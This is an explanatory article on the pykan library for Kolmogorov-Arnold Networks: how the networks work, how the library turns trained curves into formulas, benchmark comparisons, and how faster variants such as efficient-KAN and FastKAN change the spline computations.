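# The pykan library and the Kolmogorov-Arnold Network variants that followed it

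## What is pykan, and how did it spread?

pykan is an open-source Python package for building, training and inspecting Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KANs), neural networks that learn a separate curve on each of their connections. Ziming Liu, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and seven colleagues released it in spring 2024 along with the paper that introduced the networks. They had scientists in mind, people with small problems who want a formula as well as a prediction. After training, pykan can remove the parts of a network that contribute little and swap the remaining curves for named functions such as sine. The package became popular within days, and other programmers soon published variants of their own, many of them built for speed and some for images or time series.

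### The KAN layer

In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the standard neural network, each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Training changes the weights but not the function.

A KAN has its nonlinear functions on the connections. Each connection from input $i$ to output $j$ carries an edge function $\phi_{ji}$, a learned function of one variable, and the node at the far end only adds up what arrives:

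$$y_j = \sum_i \phi_{ji}(x_i)$$

A layer with $n_{in}$ inputs and $n_{out}$ outputs is thus a table of $n_{in} \times n_{out}$ curves, and a deeper network feeds the outputs of one layer into the next. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write a network's shape as a list of node counts in *KAN*, the conference version of the founding paper. For example, [2, 5, 1] means two inputs, five nodes in the middle and one output.

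KANs combine variables only by addition, but they can learn to multiply and divide. When Liu and colleagues trained a KAN to multiply two numbers, it used the identity $2xy = (x+y)^2 - (x^2+y^2)$. One middle node adds $x$ and $y$, another adds their squares, and the last layer squares the first sum and subtracts the second. For division of positive numbers, the network used $\exp(\log x - \log y)$.

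### The theorem and the roughness objection

Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold showed in the 1950s that something similar works for every continuous function. If $f$ is a continuous function of $n$ variables, each between 0 and 1, then continuous one-variable functions $g_j$ and $h_{j,i}$ exist such that

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_{j=1}^{2n+1} g_j\big(h_{j,1}(x_1) + h_{j,2}(x_2) + \dots + h_{j,n}(x_n)\big)$$

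This can be read as a two-layer KAN of shape [n, 2n+1, 1]. For ten variables it has 231 curves, so a model could seemingly learn any continuous function of ten variables by learning those curves.

The theorem guarantees only that its functions are continuous. The inner functions may be jagged, even fractal, and training that fits smooth curves to a finite set of data points may be unable to find them. Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio raised this objection in 1989, and the theorem came to be seen as sound mathematics without practical use. A few groups still built networks based on it. Most kept the two layers and the width of 2n+1, and many did not use backpropagation, the standard method for training deep networks.

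Liu and colleagues responded by giving up the theorem's fixed shape. Once a KAN layer is defined, a programmer can stack five of them, or make them as wide as the problem needs. They expect that most functions in science are smooth and built from simpler pieces, so a deeper network can represent them with smooth curves where two layers would need very irregular ones.

Liu and colleagues' demonstration uses the function $\exp\!\big(\tfrac12[\sin\pi(x_1^2+x_2^2)+\sin\pi(x_3^2+x_4^2)]\big)$, which applies squares, then sines, then an exponential. They trained a three-layer KAN of shape [4, 2, 1, 1] and a two-layer KAN of shape [4, 9, 1], the shape the theorem gives for four variables, on 3,000 random points. The three-layer network learned smooth curves and reached a lower error. The two-layer network learned functions that oscillated sharply on some connections, and it began to overfit as the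 curves gained detail. The demonstration covers only one function, whose structure matches the deeper network exactly, and Liu and colleagues concede that the benefits of depth are hard to prove in general.

Liu and colleagues prove an error bound for functions that have a KAN representation whose edge functions are all smooth enough (precisely, $k+1$ times continuously differentiable). Splines of order $k$ with $G$ intervals per curve can approximate such a function with an error of at most $C\,G^{-(k+1)}$. With cubic splines, where $k=3$, doubling the number of intervals divides that bound by 16, however many variables the function has. But the constant $C$ can still grow with the number of variables, and the result assumes the smoothness that Girosi and Poggio doubted. Liu and colleagues call this assumption strong, and warn against expecting the same rate of improvement in every application.

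The gap between the theorem and the networks has drawn criticism. According to a summary in Ecosyste.ms' *Awesome KAN(Kolmogorov-Arnold Network)*, Vikas Dhiman's review objected that the paper's content did not justify the name. The objection has some merit, because a deep KAN made of splines uses the theorem's idea of adding up one-variable functions but does not inherit its guarantee.

### Edge functions and grids

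In pykan each edge function has two parts. Hoever and Schiele (2026), in *KANLib*, give the formula as

$$\phi(x) = w_b\,\mathrm{SiLU}(x) + w_s \sum_i c_i B_i(x)$$

The $B_i$ are B-spline basis functions, smooth local bumps spaced along the input axis, and the coefficients $c_i$ set their heights. Because each bump covers only a few neighboring intervals, adjusting one coefficient changes the curve only near that bump. SiLU is the fixed function $x/(1+e^{-x})$, nearly flat for large negative inputs and close to a straight line for large positive ones. Liu and colleagues added it to make training easier. The weights $w_b$ and $w_s$ scale the two parts, and training adjusts them along with the coefficients.

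This design adds many parameters, since a cubic spline on $G$ intervals needs $G+3$ coefficients. Hoever and Schiele tested a KAN with eight inputs, 30 middle nodes and one output, using ten intervals per curve. Its 270 connections have 15 parameters each, or 4,050 in total, while an MLP of the same shape would have 270 weights and a few dozen offsets. A KAN has to work with far fewer nodes to make up the difference.

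The points that divide the input range into intervals form the grid, and pykan can change it during training in two ways.

A grid update moves the grid to where the data are. The bumps cover only the grid and the area just around it, so only the SiLU term acts on an input far outside it. Inputs to deeper layers can easily fall outside the grid because they are the outputs of earlier layers, which change during training. With five intervals, pykan's grid starts at −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. If the inputs range from −3 to 3, the package stretches the points to −3, −1.8, −0.6, 0.6, 1.8 and 3. It can also redistribute the points when the inputs are concentrated in one part of the range.

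Grid extension makes the curves finer. The user trains a KAN on a coarse grid, which is quick, and then asks for more intervals. For each edge function pykan lays down a new set of bumps $B'_j$ and picks their coefficients $c'_j$ by least squares, so that the new curve matches the old one at the data samples $x_s$:

$$\min_{c'} \sum_s \Big( \sum_j c'_j B'_j(x_s) - \sum_i c_i B_i(x_s) \Big)^2$$

Training then resumes from a network that behaves as before but can fit finer detail. MLPs have no equivalent step. The risk is overfitting. Liu advises users who see a large gap between training and test error to collect more data or shrink the network, reducing the grid size before the width.

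### May 2024

Liu and colleagues put the pykan code on GitHub in the last days of April 2024, and the paper came out within days. GitHub users can "star" a project to bookmark it, and the number of stars is a rough measure of public interest. Changelog Nightly's *pykan, OFGB, fastfetch, gaussian_surfels, MotionLCM and more!* (2024), an issue of a daily email about rising GitHub projects, listed pykan with 1,057 stars on 1 May, 878 of them added that day. Tech Garden's *Explore the Most Popular Projects and Stay Up-to-Date on the Latest Releases* (2024) and HelloGitHub's *A Brand-New Neural Network Architecture* give counts for later dates.

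| Date | pykan stars | efficient-KAN stars | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2024 | 1,057 | | Changelog Nightly |
| 2 May 2024 | 2,575 | | Changelog Nightly |
| 4 May 2024 | 5,505 | | Changelog Nightly |
| 7 May 2024 | 8,811 | 1,293 | Changelog Nightly |
| 8 May 2024 | 9,265 | 1,749 | Changelog Nightly |
| 23 May 2024 | 12,055 | 2,767 | Tech Garden |
| March 2025 | about 15,400 | | HelloGitHub |
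| 17 November 2026 | 16,345 | | HelloGitHub |

By 23 May 2024, pykan had nearly three quarters of the stars it would have in November 2026. Starring a repository takes only one click, so the early counts mostly reflect curiosity about a new kind of network.

Some of the people curious about KANs wrote their own versions. efficient-KAN, a rewrite for speed by the GitHub user Blealtan, appeared around 2 May, and within a week it was gaining about as many stars per day as pykan. FourierKAN, which builds its curves from sine and cosine waves, had 421 stars by 8 May, when Tech Garden listed it. On 7 May, Changelog Nightly recorded two new variants. ChebyKAN uses Chebyshev polynomials in place of B-splines, and FCN-KAN uses a small ordinary network in place of each curve. Convolutional-KANs, a version for images, also dates from 7 May, according to RepositoryStats' *AntonioTepsich / Convolutional-KANs*.

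By 8 May there were enough projects for the user mintisan to start awesome-kan, a public list of them. TKAN, a variant for time series, followed on 9 May. FastKAN, in which Ziyao Li of Peking University replaced the B-splines with bell curves, came out at about the same time. Ecosyste.ms' *Benchmarking and Testing FastKAN* records that Athanasios Delis had copied it by the afternoon of 10 May to begin another variant, FasterKAN, so FastKAN was public by then. Li's explanation, *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks are Radial Basis Function Networks* (2024), is dated 14 May, two weeks after pykan first appeared in the rankings.

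### Liu's note to users

Liu responded with an author's note in the project's description. An earlier copy on GitHub presents the note as a reply to the "current hype of KANs", and the text is still on the package's page, *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KANs)*, at PyPI, the index from which Python users install software. Liu explains that the code was written with small mathematics and physics examples in mind and "did not consider much optimization in efficiency or reusability", and says the attention was "way beyond my expectation". Liu apologized to people who had complained about the code and said the repository would continue to serve mainly scientific users, probably without major work on speed. For speed, Liu pointed to efficient-KAN and FourierKAN.

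The practical advice on the same page shows that Liu had small networks in mind. For a task with five inputs and one output, Liu would start with a network of shape [5, 1, 1] and three grid intervals, and widen it only if that failed, whereas MLP users commonly start with a hundred or more nodes per layer. Every example in the paper runs on a single CPU in under a day.

Liu told machine learning practitioners that KANs were probably not yet ready to plug in and use, because the settings need tuning and each field may need its own tricks. Liu cited early experience with two variants. GraphKAN's developers had suggested placing KAN layers between ordinary linear ones, and the developers of a reinforcement learning variant had suggested freezing some parameters to keep training stable. Liu was most often asked whether KANs would power the next generation of large language models. "I don't have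 good intuition about this," Liu wrote, adding that accuracy and interpretability, the two goals of KANs, can mean something quite different in a language model than in science.

The top of the same page still describes KANs as "better (sometimes much better!) than MLPs" in both accuracy and interpretability. That description is hard to square with the note, which is the better guide to what the package was for. Further down the page, Liu writes that neither kind of network can replace the other.

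### Releases since then

Liu also worked on pykan's efficiency. Hoever and Schiele report that the library adopted one of efficient-KAN's main efficiency improvements in June 2024. In August, Liu and colleagues published a second paper, *KAN 2.0*, about using the networks in scientific work. The package's 0.2 series dates from that stage of the project, and version 0.2.8 came out in November 2024.

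The founding paper appeared at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, with a more modest abstract. The 2024 abstract ended with the prospect of improving today's deep learning models, while the conference abstract recommends KANs "especially when interpretability is desired" and ends with the caveat that they can be slower to train than MLPs.

After that the package changed little. Version 0.2.8 was still the newest on PyPI in November 2026, two years after its release, and its listed requirements still include a version of PyTorch, the underlying machine learning library, from early 2024. Outside contributions had never been a large part of the project. According to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / KindXiaoming / pykan issue stats*, 31 people had proposed 39 changes by February 2025, of which the maintainers had accepted 12. HelloGitHub still marked the repository as active in March 2025,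 with 24 contributors, but as inactive in November 2026, with 26 contributors and two new stars in a week.

Research on KANs continued without new pykan releases. Context Awesome's *awesome-kan*, a list of KAN resources separate from mintisan's list of the same name, included 756 papers in June 2026. Many of those papers use a variant or their own code, so the count overstates pykan's reach. Still, when Hoever and Schiele set out that month to build a new KAN library, they compared it with pykan, efficient-KAN and FastKAN, all from spring 2024.

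## How does pykan turn a trained network into a formula?

Liu and colleagues explain the procedure through an imaginary user, Alice, who has data points from $f(x,y)=\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$ but does not know the formula. She trains a KAN that is larger than necessary, removes the parts that contribute little, and identifies each remaining curve as a known function. pykan has a command for each step.

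### From 15 curves to one formula

Alice starts with a network of shape [2, 5, 1]. It has 15 edge functions, ten leading into the middle nodes and five leading out. The command `fit` trains it, with a sparsity penalty in the loss to discourage the network from using all 15. The penalty builds on the L1 norm of an edge function, which is its average absolute output over the $N$ training samples:

$$|\phi|_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} |\phi(x_s)|$$

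Adding up the norms of all the edge functions in a layer gives the layer's norm, $|\Phi|_1$. A second quantity, the layer's entropy, measures how evenly the edge functions share that total:

$$S(\Phi) = -\sum_{i,j} \frac{|\phi_{ji}|_1}{|\Phi|_1}\,\log\frac{|\phi_{ji}|_1}{|\Phi|_1}$$

Training minimizes the prediction error plus both quantities, summed over the layers:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\Big(\mu_1 \sum_l |\Phi_l|_1 + \mu_2 \sum_l S(\Phi_l)\Big)$$

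The weights $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are usually 1, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength.

The L1 norm alone does not discourage duplicate curves, because it is the same whether one curve carries a signal or five copies carry a fifth of it each. The entropy is zero for the single curve and $\log 5$, about 1.6, for the five copies. When Liu and colleagues left the entropy term out, they got many duplicate curves. efficient-KAN later dropped this penalty on the curves' outputs for speed. The result also depends on the penalty's strength, $\lambda$. In a demonstration with five middle nodes, all five stayed active at $\lambda=0$. At 0.001, two stayed active, and they were near copies of each other with opposite signs. At 0.1, only one stayed active.

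After training, four of Alice's five middle nodes look useless, so she calls `prune`. For each middle node, pykan finds the largest L1 norm among the incoming edge functions and the largest among the outgoing ones. It keeps the node only if both exceed 0.01. One node remains, which leaves a [2, 1, 1] network with three edge functions.

The command `plot` draws them. Alice recognizes a sine wave, a parabola and an exponential, and enters her guesses:

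```
fix_symbolic(0,0,0,'sin')
fix_symbolic(0,1,0,'x^2')
fix_symbolic(1,0,0,'exp')
```

The three numbers are the layer, the input node and the output node, counted from zero. If she did not recognize a curve, `suggest_symbolic` would list the closest matches from a library of named functions. She can choose which functions the library includes. `auto_symbolic` automatically accepts the top suggestion for every curve. According to pykan's online reference, *kan package*, later plots show learned curves in black and named functions in red.

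A learned curve is rarely a plain sine or exponential, because the network may have shifted or stretched it. So pykan records the curve's inputs $x$ and outputs $y$ on the data and looks for four numbers such that

$$y \approx c\,f(ax+b)+d$$

pykan finds $a$ and $b$ by repeated grid search, and $c$ and $d$ by linear regression. For the sine curve in this example, $a$ should be $\pi$.

Alice then trains the network again. Only 12 numbers remain to adjust, four for each curve, and the error falls to the limit of the computer's precision. This is good evidence that her guesses are right, since a wrong function would normally leave an error that no choice of the 12 numbers could remove. `symbolic_formula` then uses SymPy, a Python package for algebra, to combine the three functions into one formula, $1.0\,e^{1.0y^2+1.0\sin(3.14x)}$.

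This case is favorable because the data is clean and the formula needs only three familiar curves. Even here, Liu and colleagues found that an unlucky random seed (the number that fixes the network's starting values) can leave a larger network than necessary after pruning. A grid that is too coarse also causes trouble, because the network then uses several curves where one would be enough.

### Multiplication nodes

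Products are common in scientific formulas, but a KAN whose nodes only add has to build them from squares, so its plot shows parabolas instead of a product. The squares can also combine in more than one way. The network trained on $f(x,y)=xy$ in *KAN 2.0* (2024) used $4xy=(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2$, a different identity from the one in the original KAN paper.

The 2024 paper's remedy is MultKAN, a KAN in which some nodes multiply. A multiplication node takes two sums by default and outputs their product. It has no adjustable parameters, so the sparsity penalty works as before. When trained on $xy$, a MultKAN used a single multiplication node, and all its edge functions were straight lines. Like the 2024 paper, *SINDy-KANs* (2026) uses multiplication nodes because they are simpler and easier to interpret than sums of squares.

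A KAN without them can still recover a product under good conditions. In *Geometry-Aware R-Structured Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026), pruning shrank a [2, 5, 1] network trained on $xy$ to [2, 2, 1], with a typical test error of about 0.0005. Symbolic fitting then reduced the error to about $10^{-17}$, effectively the exact product.

Spotorno, Leal Filho and Fröhlich (2026), in *Empirical Stability Analysis of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Hard-Constrained Recurrent Physics-Informed Discovery*, set a harder task. They simulated two oscillators and gave the network each equation of motion minus one term, which it had to learn. The missing term is $-0.3x^3$ for the Duffing oscillator, which depends only on the position $x$, and $(1-x^2)v$ for the Van der Pol oscillator, a product involving both position and velocity $v$. They trained each network from 100 random seeds, first on single time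 steps and then over longer stretches of motion. The scores below are the average $R^2$ between the learned and true terms. A perfect match scores 1, and a negative score is worse than guessing a constant.

| Network | Parameters | Cubic term, single steps | Product, single steps | Cubic term, longer stretches | Product, longer stretches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAN, very small | 120 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
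| KAN, small | 240 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| KAN, wide | 480 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.47 | −0.60 |
| KAN, deep | 880 | −3.15 | −0.30 | unstable | 0.75 |
| MLP, tiny | 105 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| MLP, small | 337 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| MLP, large | 4,417 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The two smallest KANs scored 0.74 and 0.79 when trained on longer stretches, ahead of the tiny MLP, so Spotorno and colleagues' description of consistent failure on products is too strong for them. But even a small KAN often learned a roughly linear surface instead of the product's curved one. The bigger KANs, which have more capacity to represent a product, did worse or varied wildly between seeds. MLPs with at least 337 parameters beat every KAN on both terms.

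Spotorno and colleagues blame unstable training, since a KAN can in principle represent a product. A follow-up with the same two oscillators, *An Embedded RISC-V Evaluation of Kolmogorov--Arnold Networks in Hard-Constrained Recurrent Physics-Informed Models* (2026), reports that the wide and deep KANs failed to converge in most seeds even on the cubic term. The original experiment did not use multiplication nodes or pykan's pruning, so it does not show how much either would have helped.

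### The compiler and the attribution score

*KAN 2.0* also introduced the kanpiler, short for "KAN compiler", which instead turns a formula into a network. It breaks the formula into a tree of operations, moves all the variables to the input layer, and fills any gaps with connections that pass their input on unchanged. It converted all 120 equations in the Feynman dataset, a standard collection of physics formulas. This tested only translation, since the kanpiler is given the formula and does not have to find it.

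A scientist can use the kanpiler to start from an approximate law and correct it with data. The user compiles the law, adds nodes or layers with `expand_width` or `expand_depth`, applies `perturb` to make the new connections trainable, and trains the result. The 2024 paper tries this on the stress in a rubber-like material, starting from the linear law that holds for small deformations. For one component of the stress, the method found the true formula after the user supplied an extra input, the determinant of the deformation. For another, the compiled network stayed close to the linear law, with a loss of 0.007, while a randomly initialized network reached the true formula and a loss of $6\times10^{-9}$.

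The third addition changed how pykan decides which parts of a network matter. The L1 norm measures an edge function by its own output, but a large output is irrelevant if the layers after it ignore it. The attribution score therefore works backwards from the result. Each output node gets a score of 1. An edge function from node $i$ to node $j$ then receives a share of node $j$'s score, and node $i$ collects the shares of all its outgoing edge functions:

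$$B_{ij} = A_j\,\frac{E_{ij}}{N_j}, \qquad A_i = \sum_j B_{ij}$$

Here $A$ is a node's score and $B$ is an edge function's score. $E_{ij}$ and $N_j$ are the standard deviations of the edge function's output and the node's output over the data.

*KAN 2.0* compares the two measures on $(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2+(x_3^2+x_4^2)^2$, in which all four variables matter equally. The attribution scores were equal, while the L1 norms wrongly made $x_3$ and $x_4$ look more important. The new score also made it possible to prune inputs. In a problem with 100 inputs, each half as important as the one before, the first five had clearly higher scores than the rest, and `prune_input` kept only those.

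### Knots and electrons

Liu and colleagues tried the original procedure on two research problems with known answers. The first comes from knot theory, where mathematicians describe a knot by its invariants, quantities that stay the same when the knot is deformed. In 2021, Alex Davies and colleagues, working with DeepMind, had trained an MLP with about 300,000 parameters to predict one invariant, the signature, from 17 others. It was right 78% of the time. A KAN of shape [17, 1, 14], with about 200 parameters, was right 81.6% of the time.

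The KAN's plot also showed at a glance that three of the 17 inputs mattered, the same three that Davies and colleagues had identified with a separate analysis. The KAN formulas were less impressive. The human researchers had written a short formula using those three quantities, and it is correct 83.1% of the time, more often than either network. The simplest KAN formula is correct 62.6% of the time. A larger KAN produced a formula that is correct 84.0% of the time, but it is a long, complicated combination of sines, exponentials and arctangents.

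Liu and colleagues then looked for relations among all 18 quantities without choosing one to predict. They trained 200 networks and found three relations, all of which they acknowledge mathematicians already knew.

The second problem concerns Anderson localization, in which disorder in a material stops electron waves from spreading. Some models have a boundary, the mobility edge, between states that spread and states that stay confined. Liu and colleagues trained KANs to distinguish the two kinds of state in simulated data, then extracted a formula for the boundary from the networks.

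For one model the theoretical boundary is $\alpha E+2V-2=0$, where $E$ is the energy, $V$ is the strength of the disorder-like potential and $\alpha$ controls the potential's shape. The user allowed only linear and quadratic functions, and automatic fitting gave a formula that classified 99.0% of the states correctly, compared with 99.2% for the theory. Dropping the formula's four small extra terms and dividing by the leading coefficient gives $\alpha E+2.14V-2.59=0$, which has the same form as the theoretical boundary but different coefficients.

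The other model has the boundary $E+e^p=V\cosh p$, where $p$ sets how quickly the coupling between sites fades with distance. Automatic fitting gave a complicated formula with nested sines, arctangents and exponentials, at 97.1% accuracy. The user then pruned the network and made every curve linear or quadratic except those that depend on $p$. Using $\cosh$ for those curves gave a simpler formula with 96.9% accuracy (96.6% in the accompanying table), and using quadratics gave an even simpler one with 95.4%. Neither is as compact as the theoretical formula. The $\cosh$ version, for example, has squares of sums in place of the product $V\cosh p$, a difficulty that multiplication nodes later addressed.

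### Good guesses and bad benchmarks

The $\cosh$ in that example came from a user who suspected the answer. Without such a hunch, a user can choose a wrong function because it fits closely. In a *KAN 2.0* test on the kinetic energy of a fast-moving particle, the right function was $x^{-1/2}$, but `suggest_symbolic` gave $x^{1/2}$ a slightly better score because the network had learned the curve imperfectly. A physicist would reject $x^{1/2}$ because the energy must grow without limit near the speed of light, but a user in an unfamiliar field might well accept it.

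pykan now makes guesses cheaper to test. It saves a version of the model at every change, and `rewind` returns to an earlier one. In an example on relativistic mass, the network was using two related input quantities where one should be enough. Removing one and retraining left an error of 0.00065. The user rewound, removed the other instead, and got 0.000002, which settled the question. This works well when there are two candidates, but a large network with dozens of ambiguous curves would need far more trials.

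Fully automatic fitting also now has stronger alternatives. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) compares fitting in the style of `auto_symbolic` with newer procedures on ten datasets, using repeated seeds. At one fixed setting, the newer procedures had the lowest average error on eight datasets, though one of those averages comes from fewer successful runs. The older style had the lowest average error on the other two, both times with FastKAN as the network.

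KAN ranked second to last on GEOBENCH, a benchmark for methods that search for formulas in data. The only method below it, EQL, is also a neural network. Liu and colleagues suggest that KANs do badly because they are flexible enough to fit data well with curves that correspond to no formula.

They also reply that benchmarks don't measure two strengths of KANs. A user can watch a KAN train and see what is going wrong, whereas a failed formula search gives few clues. A KAN can also reveal a function that is absent from the library. Trained on $\exp(J_0(20x)+y^2)$, where $J_0$ is a Bessel function, a KAN learned the rapidly oscillating curve of $J_0$. A formula search without Bessel functions in its library could not have found the expression. Both advantages are real, but they depend on an expert who can read the plots and recognize a Bessel function. For someone who wants a formula without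 that work, the GEOBENCH ranking is more relevant.

### Choosing named functions during training

pykan trains the curves first and names them afterwards, so nothing in the training favors curves that have names. Some newer methods bring the named functions into training. *Symbolic--KAN* (2026) builds them into the network's layers, and Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, let named functions and splines compete on every connection. They first posted their method, S2KAN, in December 2025 and revised the paper in October 2026.

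In S2KAN each edge function is a sum of candidates, such as $x$, $\sin x$, $1/x$, several waves or polynomials, and the usual B-spline with its SiLU term. Each candidate has a gate that switches it on or off. Gradient descent can't train an on-off switch directly, so during training each gate takes random values between 0 and 1, including exactly 0 and 1, and the network learns the probability that the gate is open. After training, S2KAN keeps the candidates whose gates have a probability above one half of being open.

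The loss sets accuracy against size:

$$\ell = \tfrac12\log(\text{MSE}) + \beta\,\frac{k\log n}{2n}$$

MSE is the mean squared error, $n$ the number of training samples, $k$ the expected number of parameters in use and $\beta$ the weight on size. A named function adds one parameter to $k$, while a spline in the networks below adds 15. A spline is kept only where it reduces the error enough to justify the extra parameters.

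Bagrow and Bongard compared S2KAN with standard KANs on four real datasets, using ten data splits and three seeds for each split. The last two columns give the share of active curves that a single named function, shifted and scaled, matches to within 10% of the curve's standard deviation. All figures are medians.

| Dataset | Test R², KAN | Test R², S2KAN | Parameters, KAN | Parameters, S2KAN | Nameable curves, KAN | Nameable curves, S2KAN |
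|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 0.911 | 0.912 | 450 | 104 | 14% | 33% |
| Concrete strength | 0.915 | 0.894 | 6,720 | 76 | 26% | 82% |
| Power plant output | 0.932 | 0.937 | 375 | 37 | 13% | 50% |
| Superconductor temperature | 0.696 | 0.682 | 450 | 61 | 3% | 25% |

Given the figures for standard KANs, `auto_symbolic` would replace most of these curves with a poor match. However, the comparison somewhat favors S2KAN because the standard KANs kept all their edge functions. The table therefore does not show what pykan's own penalty and pruning would have achieved.

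The smaller models also made more realistic predictions in some respects. Concrete normally gains strength as it ages, but the standard KANs predicted a loss of more than one megapascal at some point for 63.5% of the recipes. S2KAN predicted such a loss for 8.8%, although its overall error on concrete was slightly higher.

S2KAN lost more accuracy on problems with known formulas. Bagrow and Bongard tested ten formulas with three network shapes each and counted how often the typical error was at most 1% of the target's standard deviation. Standard KANs met this threshold in 29 of the 30 cases and S2KAN in 23. S2KAN's worst drop was on $\sin(x^2)\cos(x)-1$, where its median $R^2$ fell to 0.80 with the largest network. On a simulated three-species ecosystem, the same weight on size cut the parameters from 405 to about 88, but the prediction error rose more than fivefold and the typical model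 no longer reproduced the system's chaotic behavior. A lower weight preserved more of the accuracy but produced a larger model.

Nameable curves do not guarantee a readable formula either. The typical S2KAN for concrete has 61 active curves, and a single expression containing them all would be much longer than the line pykan printed for Alice.

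## Why was pykan slow, and what did the faster versions change?

pykan does a great deal of work that prediction alone does not need. Its original code calculated the same spline values many times over, ran separate code for named functions, and stored the output of every edge function. efficient-KAN cut out the repetition, while FastKAN and ChebyKAN replaced the splines with functions that are quicker to calculate. None of the three has pykan's tools for turning a network into a formula.

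### Where the time went

A cubic B-spline bump consists of several polynomial pieces, and pykan builds it in rounds with the Cox–de Boor recursion. The starting functions are blocks, each equal to 1 on one grid interval and 0 elsewhere. Each round blends neighboring functions into smoother ones:

$$B_{i,k}(x) = \frac{x-t_i}{t_{i+k}-t_i}\,B_{i,k-1}(x) + \frac{t_{i+k+1}-x}{t_{i+k+1}-t_{i+1}}\,B_{i+1,k-1}(x)$$

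Here the $t_i$ are the grid points and $k$ is the order. The recursion turns the blocks into triangles, then quadratic bumps, then cubic ones. A curve with ten intervals needs three extra intervals at each end, so for a single input number the code calculates 16 blocks, 15 triangles, 14 quadratic bumps and 13 cubic bumps, or 58 values in total. It must finish each round before starting the next. Li describes this recursion and the grid updates as the severe bottlenecks that FastKAN was meant to remove.

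Much of the spline computation produces zeros, because at most four of the 13 cubic basis functions are nonzero at any point. In the ordinary PyTorch version, the amount of spline computation grows with the number of intervals. *Want to train KANS at scale?* (2024) presents Warp-KAN, a version that avoids this growth.

The original pykan also repeated the recursion needlessly. Hoever and Schiele explain that it copied each input once for every output of the layer, then evaluated the splines on all the copies. For a layer with 8 inputs and 30 outputs and a batch of 1,024 samples, pykan evaluated splines at 1,024 × 8 × 30 = 245,760 values, although only 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 of them were distinct. At 58 calculations per value, it did about 14 million calculations instead of about 475,000.

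The waste grows with the number of outputs, so it matters little in the tiny networks Liu had in mind but a great deal in wide ones. *Learning Expressive Random Feature Models via Parametrized Activations* (2024) reports that the original KAN struggled on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, as the network grew wider, so the paper's experiments used efficient-KAN.

The third cause is the symbolic branch, the code in each pykan layer for named functions that a user may later substitute for the splines. According to *KAN 2.0*, the computations in this branch do not run in parallel, which makes them slow in a large network. pykan also saves intermediate values, including the edge outputs that its plots and sparsity penalty need. *A preliminary study on continual learning in computer vision using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) points out that storing these values takes considerable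 memory and is not needed for prediction. Users who want only predictions can call `model.speed()`, which turns off the symbolic branch and the saving.

### efficient-KAN

efficient-KAN relies on a simple fact about a KAN layer. All the connections leaving one input receive the same number, and if they share a grid, their bumps have the same heights at that number. Only the coefficients differ. The layer's output is

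$$y_j = \sum_i w_{b,ji}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(x_i) + \sum_i \sum_m \big(w_{s,ji}\,c_{jim}\big)\,B_m(x_i)$$

and the heights $B_m(x_i)$ do not depend on the output $j$. efficient-KAN calculates them once per input.

The rest is matrix multiplication, which PyTorch and modern processors perform very quickly. In the example, each sample has 8 × 13 = 104 bump heights, so the batch forms a table of 1,024 rows and 104 columns. efficient-KAN first multiplies the spline weights $w_s$ into the coefficients and arranges the results in a table of 104 rows and 30 columns, then multiplies the two tables. A second, smaller multiplication handles the SiLU terms.

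This shortcut sums over bumps and inputs in one multiplication, so it returns only the 30 totals, not the individual edge outputs. A node's total of 5 could come from edge outputs of 2 and 3, or 10 and −5. pykan's L1 penalty differs between these cases, since the absolute values add up to 5 in the first and 15 in the second, but calculating it requires each edge function's output on the data. efficient-KAN never calculates those outputs separately, so it penalizes the average absolute size of each edge function's spline coefficients instead.

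The replacement penalty indicates less reliably which connections matter. It counts a coefficient even when no data fall in the region that coefficient affects, and it omits both the SiLU term and the spline weight $w_s$. Training can therefore lower the penalty without changing the curve, by shrinking the coefficients and enlarging $w_s$ to compensate.

efficient-KAN kept grid updates but dropped grid extension, and it has no commands for pruning or symbolic fitting. A user could still reconstruct each curve from its stored coefficients after training, but would have to write the code. On simple tasks the loss of features does not seem to affect the predictions. The continual-learning study found the two packages directly comparable when it trained them on a series of one-dimensional peaks.

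In June 2024, pykan adopted the single spline evaluation. Its other features still worked, because a program can calculate the bump heights once and still compute each edge's output separately. Merging everything into one matrix multiplication would have removed those separate outputs, which pykan's penalty and plots depend on.

### FastKAN

FastKAN goes further and removes the recursion. Its basis functions are Gaussians, or bell curves, and Li's project page, *FastKAN* (2024), gives them as

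$$b_i(u) = \exp\!\left(-\Big(\frac{u-u_i}{h}\Big)^2\right)$$

where $u_i$ is the center of the bell and $h$ sets its width. Each value takes one exponential, with no earlier rounds to wait for.

The substitution works because a cubic B-spline bump on an even grid already looks much like a bell curve. A Gaussian with the same peak and with $h$ equal to about 0.85 grid spacings gives these heights:

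| Distance from center, in grid spacings | Cubic B-spline | Scaled Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.479 | 0.471 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 1.5 | 0.021 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.003 |

On an even grid, the B-spline bumps away from the ends are shifted copies of each other, so a single width suits them all. On an uneven grid, each bump has its own width and may lean to one side, while a Gaussian is always symmetric. Hoever and Schiele show that rescaling the Gaussians cannot make up for this. FastKAN therefore loses pykan's ability to concentrate grid points where most of the data are.

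FastKAN also has no grid updates, which move the grid to fit the data, so it needs another way to keep inputs within reach of the bells. *Want to train KANS at scale?* notes that learning in a KAN without grid updates can stall when inputs leave the grid. FastKAN moves the data to fit the grid using layer normalization, a standard operation that shifts and scales the inputs to a layer so that, for each sample, they average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1.

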